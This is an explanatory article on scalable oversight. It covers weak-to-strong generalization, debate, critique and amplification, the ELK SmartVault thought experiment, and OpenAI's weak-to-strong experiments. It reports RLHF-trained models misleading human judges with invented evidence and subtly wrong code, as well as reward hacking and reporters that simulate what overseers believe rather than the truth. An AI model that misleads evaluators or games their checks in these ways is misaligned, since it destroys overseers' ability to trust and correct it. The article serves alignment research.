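# Weak-to-strong generalization and argument-based oversight as ways to elicit knowledge that humans cannot check

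## Two ways to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization and argument-based oversight are two approaches to training an AI model on questions that its human supervisors cannot reliably answer. In weak-to-strong training, developers fine-tune a capable model on labels that contain mistakes, hoping it will become more accurate than the labels. In argument-based oversight, AI models help the supervisor reach a better verdict by debating each other, criticising an answer or splitting a hard question into easier ones, and developers then train the model on that verdict. Both approaches address scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Some authors use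 the term only for methods that strengthen the supervisor.

The hope behind both methods is that the model already knows the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but may not report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a model which accurately predicts the results of a complicated plan must have worked out facts along the way, some of which never appear in its output.

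Suppose a model writes a million lines of code and someone asks it whether the code is safe to run. The model may represent internally that one routine copies private files to an outside server. No human reviewer can read the whole program closely enough to find that routine, so none can tell whether the answer "safe" is true. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example.

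Engineers already face changes on this scale. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude model to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The change added over a million lines. Sumner relied on an existing test suite with about a million assertions, and on separate copies of the model used only to find faults in the new code. The tests could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. They would help less with a newly written program that might do harm in ways nobody had thought to test for.

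### Where ordinary training breaks down

Developers usually teach a model a task in one of two ways. They can fine-tune it to reproduce correct answers collected from people, or they can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues observe that RLHF works very well when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

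Human mistakes in labeling long programs do more damage than random mistakes because they form a pattern that a model can learn. If reviewers tend to pass code that looks tidy, a model that matches their labels perfectly will also pass malware that looks tidy. RLHF adds to the problem because it optimizes for whatever raters approve. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

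Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They applied RLHF to one small model that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. Then they paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training, allowing three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while their correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write less readable programs that were partly wrong but passed the evaluators' own tests.

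The programming result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. But the reading task showed the same pattern with a reward model trained on ordinary user preferences, as acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. More time would presumably have helped the evaluators, but no realistic amount would be enough if they had a million lines to read.

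### Relying on generalization

Weak-to-strong training keeps the flawed labels and depends on the model learning something more accurate than the labels themselves. In the running example, security engineers label several thousand programs as safe or unsafe. They get most of the short ones right but miss subtle faults in the longer ones. The developers fine-tune a strong model on these labels and then ask it about the million-line program. Burns and colleagues argue that this could work because a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user wanted. The labels then only have to indicate which of the things it already represents the model should report, rather than teach it a new skill.

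The engineers could also leave the long programs unlabeled. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) treats that as a separate problem, in which hard tasks have no labels rather than untrustworthy ones.

The model may learn the engineers' blind spots along with their judgment, because training rewards it for matching their labels, mistakes included. The research group EleutherAI notes that weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the model not becoming too good at predicting its training labels. It matters whether the model first learns to identify what is unsafe or what these engineers would call unsafe.

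Experiments on this question compare three performances. The weak supervisor is the source of the imperfect labels. The strong student is the stronger model trained on them. The strong ceiling is that same stronger model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues, who trained GPT-4-class models on labels from a GPT-2-level model, summarise the comparison as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

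$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}$$

In a hypothetical case, the supervisor labels 60% of programs correctly, the student reaches 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

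Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't measure the size of the gap. A supervisor at 78% and a student at 79.2%, with the same ceiling, also give 0.6. PGR doesn't show which questions the student still gets wrong either, and in the invented case the student gets 28% of them wrong. A developer who needs the answer for one particular program can't get it from an average. The essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls it, to some extent, a "leap of faith" to use the method on tasks that nobody can evaluate.

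### Helping the supervisor judge

Ansh's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* contrasts this with a second approach, strengthening the overseer until ordinary training works again. The second approach relies on the fact that people can often recognise a flaw they could not have found. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a human can do unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, but for others they can only judge the result, as with a robot doing a backflip. In still harder tasks, a human would miss an answer's flaws until someone pointed them out, and the criticism may itself contain a flaw that needs pointing out.

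In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge, who decides which is right. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and training rewards whichever one the judge picks. Asked whether the million-line program is safe, one debater says it is. The other quotes a routine that sends files to an outside address. The first replies that nothing in the program ever calls that routine, and the second quotes the line that does. By this point the judge has read perhaps thirty lines. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a large input in this way, provided these parts cannot be faked. Their central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question, although theoretical work has analysed idealised versions of debate.

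Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A consultant told to defend "safe" would never mention the routine that leaks files. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also have the judge answer without help. They warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is wrong so often, so the unaided judge is an important second comparison.

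Critique is simpler than debate because a model only lists the faults in an answer and a human evaluates them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labellers who saw model-written critiques found more flaws at every level of severity, and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) extended the idea to model-written code, where critique has since become routine. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that OpenAI's automated reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by its coding agent, and that 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code.

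The reviewer could also catch many serious faults with a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code, which supports the idea that checking work takes less computation than producing it. However, the difference was smaller for AI-written code than for human-written code. The test also included only faults that people had already identified, so it does not measure how well the reviewer catches faults that people would miss.

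Decomposition means splitting a hard question into easier ones whose answers someone can check and combine. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a training procedure called iterated amplification. A human picks subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the human combines the results into an answer to the original question. The model is then trained to give that combined answer directly. The cycle repeats, and as the model improves, the human can give it harder subquestions.

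For the long program, the human might ask which parts can open a network connection, then what data each of those parts can reach, and so on down to functions short enough to read, so nobody has to see the whole program. Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned them almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. However, a hand-coded algorithm split up the questions instead of a human, so the experiment shows that the training can be stable but not whether people can split up real questions.

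### Testing on questions with known answers

Researchers need the right answers to score any of these methods, but nobody has them for the tasks that matter most. They therefore choose tasks with known answers and hide those answers from the supervisor. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman and colleagues developed it from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end.

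In the first experiment of this kind, Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys in place of experts. People with a chat assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points on exam questions and on reading questions with a five-minute limit, and they beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. Only four participants were counted per task. The team excluded a fifth participant from each group for scoring too high unaided (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others), because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model.

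Later experiments create the gap in different ways, and often put a small model in the human's place to save time and money.

| Study | Who stands in for the human supervisor | What the stand-in lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Paid participants | Specialist knowledge, or time to read the passage |
| Michael and colleagues | Human judges | The story that the question is about |
| Burns and colleagues | A smaller language model | The student's scale of pretraining |
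| Kenton and colleagues | A weaker language model | The source text on some tasks, only ability on others |

A small model is an imperfect substitute for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human judgment in detail, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors are now. They also note that today's pretraining data already contains human-level answers, so the knowledge in these experiments may be unusually easy to elicit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a difference between human and model judges in a study where about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the question. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings. A poor result with a model judge may therefore underestimate how much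 debate would help a person.

### What each approach takes for granted

For weak-to-strong training to work, the difference between safe and unsafe programs has to be salient in the model, meaning that a little fine-tuning, or a simple probe of the model's internal activity, readily picks it up. The difference may not be salient even if some part of the computation depends on the routine that leaks files. The safety difference also has to be more salient than the difference between programs the engineers would pass and programs they would fail. These two distinctions coincide wherever the engineers are right, so most of the labels are consistent with both.

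One reason for caution is Wen and colleagues' finding that a probing method that was almost perfect at detecting deliberately planted bad behaviour did no better than chance at detecting misleading answers produced by RLHF. The models may have represented their errors in a form the probe could not detect, or they may not have known they were wrong, in which case there was no knowledge to elicit.

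Argument-based oversight can work even when knowledge is harder to elicit, because the reward for winning gives a debater reason to bring it out. But it assumes that the model can explain an answer in steps that a weaker judge can check. A debater can easily do this for a routine that sends private files to a stranger, by quoting the code. It may not be able to do so for a fault that arises only when a thousand harmless-looking functions interact, or when the model sorts safe programs from unsafe ones by patterns it cannot put into words. In that last case, debate would give the judge little evidence, but training the model on labels from other programs might still get it to report what it had found.

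## The diamond in the vault: a thought experiment in which both approaches can fail

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues describe a model that knows something simple and important, then look for a training method that would make the model report it. They assume favorable conditions, such as labels without mistakes and AI assistants that never mislead, and reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it would still produce a false answer. Their objections apply both to argument-based oversight and to weak-to-strong training, which got its name two years later.

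### The vault and its camera

In the thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor, which uses recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

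The ratings depend only on what the video shows. One sequence of actions might stop a thief, while another lets the thief leave with the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same footage, so they get the same rating. More cameras would make tampering harder, but the search would then favour plans that fooled all of them, and Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on the cameras being too hard to fool.

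To predict that footage, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people can label every case correctly. They hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

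### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which the probability of each variable's values depends on the variables that feed into it, so observing some variables allows inferences about the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

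A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and picks the human description that fits. If a thief has the diamond, it answers "no" whatever the camera shows. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
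|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tampers in a way nobody could notice | No | Yes | No |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, the average penalty for answers that depart from the labels. With $n$ labelled cases $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and a penalty $\ell$ for each answer, the loss of a reporter $r$ is

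$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(r(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Both reporters give the labelled answer in every case that people can label correctly, so both have a loss of zero. A million more cases of the same kind would leave them tied. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on one solution among several that fit equally well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the system's choice between them to a coin flip.

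Mistaken labels make the wrong reporter fit the training data better. Suppose people also label some cases of undetectable tampering, and answer "yes" because the diamond looks safe. If these cases make up 5% of the data, the direct translator disagrees with 5% of the labels and the human simulator with none. This is the worst case for weak-to-strong training, because a student that fits such labels closely is probably simulating its supervisor. Researchers have measured how much real students copy their supervisors' errors, using GPT-4-class models.

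Christiano and colleagues consider bad labels the easier half of the problem. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than some alternative, and could train AI critics to point out how that person might be mistaken. They could also find and recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, but one that needs a billion might require fewer than one error in a billion, and weak supervisors make mistakes far more often than that.

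### Giving the human better arguments

If the labels cover only what people already understand, the obvious remedy is to help people understand more. In a simple version that needs no AI, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

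But a more thorough simulator could check all hundred. It would match the operator's labels throughout training and still fail when the AI used an attack unknown to any human, such as corrupting the computer's memory through a transistor effect that no physicist has described.

Debate and iterated amplification are meant to extend human knowledge. AI assistants would propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results in steps that people could check. The human operator would then use everything they had learned to label the vault's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assume that this works and that the assistants are honest. (Whether a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument is a separate problem.) Under these assumptions, the simulator would have to imitate a person with the best explanations available.

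Their counterexample is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, may need less compute to acquire knowledge than any process that produces explanations. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model might take far more compute to train. If the same holds for the vault, the predictor will use facts that the assistants could not have conveyed with the same compute, and a plan that depends on those facts could fool the assisted human too. The reporter that simulates this human would then give a false answer.

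This is the worst case for argument-based oversight, and it depends on limited computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor, because developers would otherwise be tempted to skip it. With unlimited computation, the assistants might eventually explain everything. Christiano and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent has this advantage, and they accept that someone could defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent learns.

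Another proposal is to use gradient descent to improve the human's own picture of the world. Imitative generalization, a speculative method, searches for the changes to a person's beliefs that would let that person, with AI help, make the best predictions. The human could then use the improved picture to label difficult cases. But the picture that predicts best might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", only quantities for which people have no words. In that case, the human could predict the video very well and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was there.

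Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things a person or a model uses to describe the world. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. People might still recognise the right mapping once they saw it. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving humanity the code of the simulation we live in. They suggest that the match between the code and everyday objects could become obvious within a few years, even if discovering the code would have taken tens of thousands. They could not describe a procedure that would find the match for any model.

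### Information that nobody can check

Christiano had described the general problem in 2020 as one of inaccessible information. A fact is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets checkable facts right would also supply it, as when a model trained to predict the next day can also predict the next month. Everything else is inaccessible. What Alice will say is accessible because anyone can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may be inaccessible, even if a model predicts her words by representing her thoughts.

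*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the difficulty with a world where people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of planetary positions could predict those positions many days ahead, and people could check the predictions by looking at the sky. The network might internally use something equivalent to the law of gravity, but accurate predictions alone would not reveal that law.

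Argument-based oversight would let humans check more facts, and weak-to-strong training would elicit more facts by generalizing from answers humans can check. Both approaches fail to elicit a fact when no practical argument leads to it and training on checkable answers does not get the model to report it.

Christiano worries most about a model that gives whatever answer would most please the person training it. A capable model can work out that answer from what it already represents, and this policy will pass any test the trainers can devise, provided the model understands the test. Such a model is more flexible than a reporter that merely imitates human conclusions, because it can tell the truth wherever someone might check.

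Ignoring inaccessible facts would be damaging. Christiano compared it to running a company only on quick experiments with easily measured results. The company would use up whatever it could not measure, including the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers. For these reasons, Christiano doubted that amplification or debate could be a complete solution, but he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available at the time.

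### Penalties for simplicity, speed and consistency

Since the two reporters can agree on every label, Christiano and colleagues next try to separate them by how they compute their answers. They add a penalty $R$ to the loss, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets its weight:

$$\text{total loss}(r) = L(r) + \lambda R(r)$$

When both reporters fit the labels perfectly, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The difficulty is finding a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

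A simplicity penalty favours a translator over a human simulator only as long as the translator is smaller. It might be smaller, because it needs only the definitions of some human concepts in the predictor's terms, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the human model has a fixed size $h$, and the translator's size $t(n)$ can grow with the size $n$ of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to $t(n)$, so it could exceed $h$.

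"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only coarse counts of live cells, and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. A translator must store the full cell pattern of each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to reason about objects grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator may be the simpler reporter.

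A penalty on computation time relies on a different advantage of the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to infer a human's beliefs from the video. A large predictor is a problem here too, because looking things up among $10^{13}$ variables takes a lot of computation, and human inference may be fairly easy for the questions that appear in training. Harder questions do not necessarily help, because neither reporter could handle a case that depended on an encrypted message. Still, Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would make answering honestly faster, and they considered this idea more promising than the earlier ones.

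They also tried to reward reporters for using early stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor works out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out the final video, so an honest reporter could answer sooner than one that waits for the video. Their counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is safe will therefore finish before the honest one.

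Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the internal layout of one predictor, while a simulator needs only the actions and a video. However, a simulator could store a description of the intended predictor and output nonsense for any other. That description might be short if the predictor is simple, such as a simulation built on a few physical laws.

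Consistency checks compare answers across many cases, and odd correlations between those answers can expose a human simulator. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber. An innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, is associated with a 49% chance of camera tampering, but people who notice the action put that chance at 1%. The predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. When it does, people find a successful defence and tampering equally likely, so the human simulator reports each in about 25% of all cases. It almost never reports both, although two independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports 49% for tampering and 1% for a successful defence, with no such correlation.

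A dishonest reporter could start from the simulator's answers and adjust them until the suspicious correlations disappeared. This would require information about where human expectations are wrong, which a modest model could supply. If the human's net has size $N$, the correcting model might have size $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, so cheating would take far less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may yet give honesty a large advantage.

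### Why one bad case is enough

Christiano and colleagues treat the research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a predictor for which that method would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows better, but not that the situation is likely. Disputes about what counts as a diamond, or as knowledge, do not count as counterexamples.

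They set this standard because a method that works on models of human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. The game is also quick, since they can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to test one. However, a counterexample doesn't show how often a method would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

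For developers who have to act without such a solution, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" recommends training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Even a lone alarm is worth taking seriously, because a human simulator would rarely raise one that a person would not. The paper also recommends using debate and amplification to improve the labels, together with deliberately tricky cases. This amounts to an early proposal for combining better supervision with better generalization, though the paper expects it to fail for large models that carry out learning or optimization of their own.

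### Whether real networks would be kinder

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor has already computed most of what the reporter needs. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a more specific reason for optimism. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself, and many kinds of mind or machine will learn roughly the same simple summaries. The position of a diamond is such a summary, because a thief, a buyer and an insurer all need to know where the diamond is but not where each of its atoms is.

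If the hypothesis holds for the predictor, one compact part of the network may represent the diamond even as the network grows. The translator would then stay small, and a penalty on complexity could favour it. Debate would also benefit, because the model would represent its knowledge in concepts that a judge shares.

John Wentworth, a leading proponent, put the probability that the hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about at about 70%, and later at 85% or more, in a comment on *the natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*. He was less sure that human values themselves are natural abstractions, but the question about the diamond doesn't require them to be. These are one researcher's estimates, and *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the field, lists at most ten people working on the subject full-time. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues could recognise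 some of the structures inside language models but not many others, and thought models might become harder to understand as they improved.

Even a predictor with a neat internal variable for the diamond might have another for what the person watching believes about the diamond. Predicting people's behaviour requires some model of their beliefs, and a reporter could reuse that model. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, translation would be easier, but training might still pick the wrong variable to translate. Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about looking for a "diamond" neuron directly, because researchers might find one that represents what a human thinks. Both neurons would give the same reading on every ordinary video. To tell them apart, researchers would need a case in which they knew of tampering that the person watching had missed, or evidence about how each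 neuron connects to the rest of the network.

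## GPT-4-class models trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model

Christiano and colleagues showed that a model could imitate its supervisor without any label revealing it. Only experiments can show how often ordinary training leads to this. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published a large experiment in which a small language model stood in for the human supervisor and a much larger one stood in for a future system that people cannot check. The largest student model was GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

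All the models were base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. "GPT-2-level" describes a supervisor's rough ability, since the original GPT-2 was not among the models.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling

The experiment covered 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions, so a multiple-choice science question became several questions, each asking whether one answer was correct. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50%.

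For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of the questions, then used it to label the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes". They fine-tuned a large model on these labels to produce the strong student, and separately fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels to produce the strong ceiling.

In the chess task, the model read the moves leading to a position and had to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student. The models' pretraining data already included many games by good players, but the moves in those games were not always the best ones.

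For the last task, the models predicted which of two chatbot responses people had preferred, using OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models. This task is the closest to real alignment work. However, Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train an assistant with them, so the results do not show whether an assistant could learn to exploit the student's remaining errors.

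### Students usually beat their supervisors

With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, students did better than their supervisors in almost every combination of student and supervisor size. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with both student and supervisor size.

The chess results were less encouraging. PGR was above 40% when the two models were close in size, but near zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some large students play worse than they had before.

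In reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They could not explain why PGR was so much higher on the language tasks.

Other researchers have found the basic effect in openly available models. EleutherAI trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on labels from a half-billion-parameter model, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) reports the effect in all three areas.

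In a side experiment relevant to engineers who can label only short programs, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Rewarding the student for confidence

The most successful change to plain fine-tuning was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. For a question $x$, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the weak supervisor's. The loss is

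$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from a target. In the first term, the target is the supervisor's label. In the second, it is the student's own answer rounded to yes or no, so $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

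Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 30% chance of being unsafe and the student gives it 80%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 30%. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and a threshold below 0.8, the combined target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, which is close to the student's original prediction.

The weight on the student's own predictions starts at zero because the student first needs to learn what the task is. Over the first fifth of training, it rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold for counting a prediction as "yes" is adjusted so that half of each batch passes it. This relies on knowing how common each answer is, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

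With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student almost matched the ceiling. But small students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain fine-tuning, and it helped little or hurt performance when the two models were close in size.

EleutherAI used smaller models and found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps. The loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This fits OpenAI's results, in which the loss also made little difference for models of around that size.

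EleutherAI also tried relabelling the training data with the student's answers and training a fresh copy of the student on them. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI expected that after many rounds a student might settle on whatever distinction was most salient to it, even if it had nothing to do with the task. The confidence loss also relies on the student's own opinions, so it could amplify a mistaken belief in the same way.

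### Smaller steps and more familiar material

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in ability with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for the next. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models on the chess puzzles, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Performance gap recovered (PGR) improved, especially for the largest students. Plain fine-tuning on chess had worked well only across small gaps, so bootstrapping was most likely to help there. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

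"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested generative fine-tuning for reward modelling. Before the student saw any weak labels, it was trained to predict the text of the conversations and both responses, without being given the preferences. This was meant to make the qualities that distinguish good responses more salient. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned from better answers than its supervisor could recognise.

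Many standard remedies for noisy labels failed in early trials, including stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

Later work has had more success with choosing labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct. Students trained on the labels selected this way matched, and sometimes exceeded, students trained on correct labels in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Training such a predictor normally requires some questions with known answers, which may not exist for the tasks that matter most. Filtering can also discard difficult questions along with the bad labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting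 in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) therefore improves both the labels and the questions, and reaches a PGR of up to 100% in mathematics with some models.

### How much students copied mistakes

A student that perfectly fitted unlimited labels from its supervisor would become a copy of it. Burns and colleagues saw the beginnings of this when the gap between the models was large. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. It was learning the supervisor's typical errors rather than memorising individual examples, since each example was new to it.

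Stopping training at the best point would have raised the final PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels. A developer could instead stop when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out data, but this gave only about a third of the gain.

Agreement between the two models is another sign of copying. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. In the experiments, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors.

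Larger students copied the weak supervisor's errors less than smaller students did. A simple account of overfitting would predict the opposite, because larger models have more capacity to learn the errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that smaller models' errors may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

They tested this explanation by controlling the supervisor's errors. In one experiment, both supervisor and student were simple classifiers that read the activations of the same language model as it processed science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the activations, while the student could use all of them and could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's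 error rate. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

In another test on the language tasks, all the wrong labels were on the longest questions. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. Engineers who misjudge long programs could create a similar pattern, so their labels might harm a student more than equally accurate labels from a small model.

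### What the probes showed about salience

Burns and colleagues explain their results by salience, which EleutherAI describes in terms of prior probabilities. The labels fit the supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. If so, training on more of these flawed labels could make the student worse, by providing enough evidence to outweigh that prior.

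One way to measure salience is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing the model. Burns and colleagues compared probes with full fine-tuning on a subset of the language tasks:

| Training of the large model | How the researchers obtained its answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | Probe trained on correct labels | 72% |
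| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | The model's own output | 82% |

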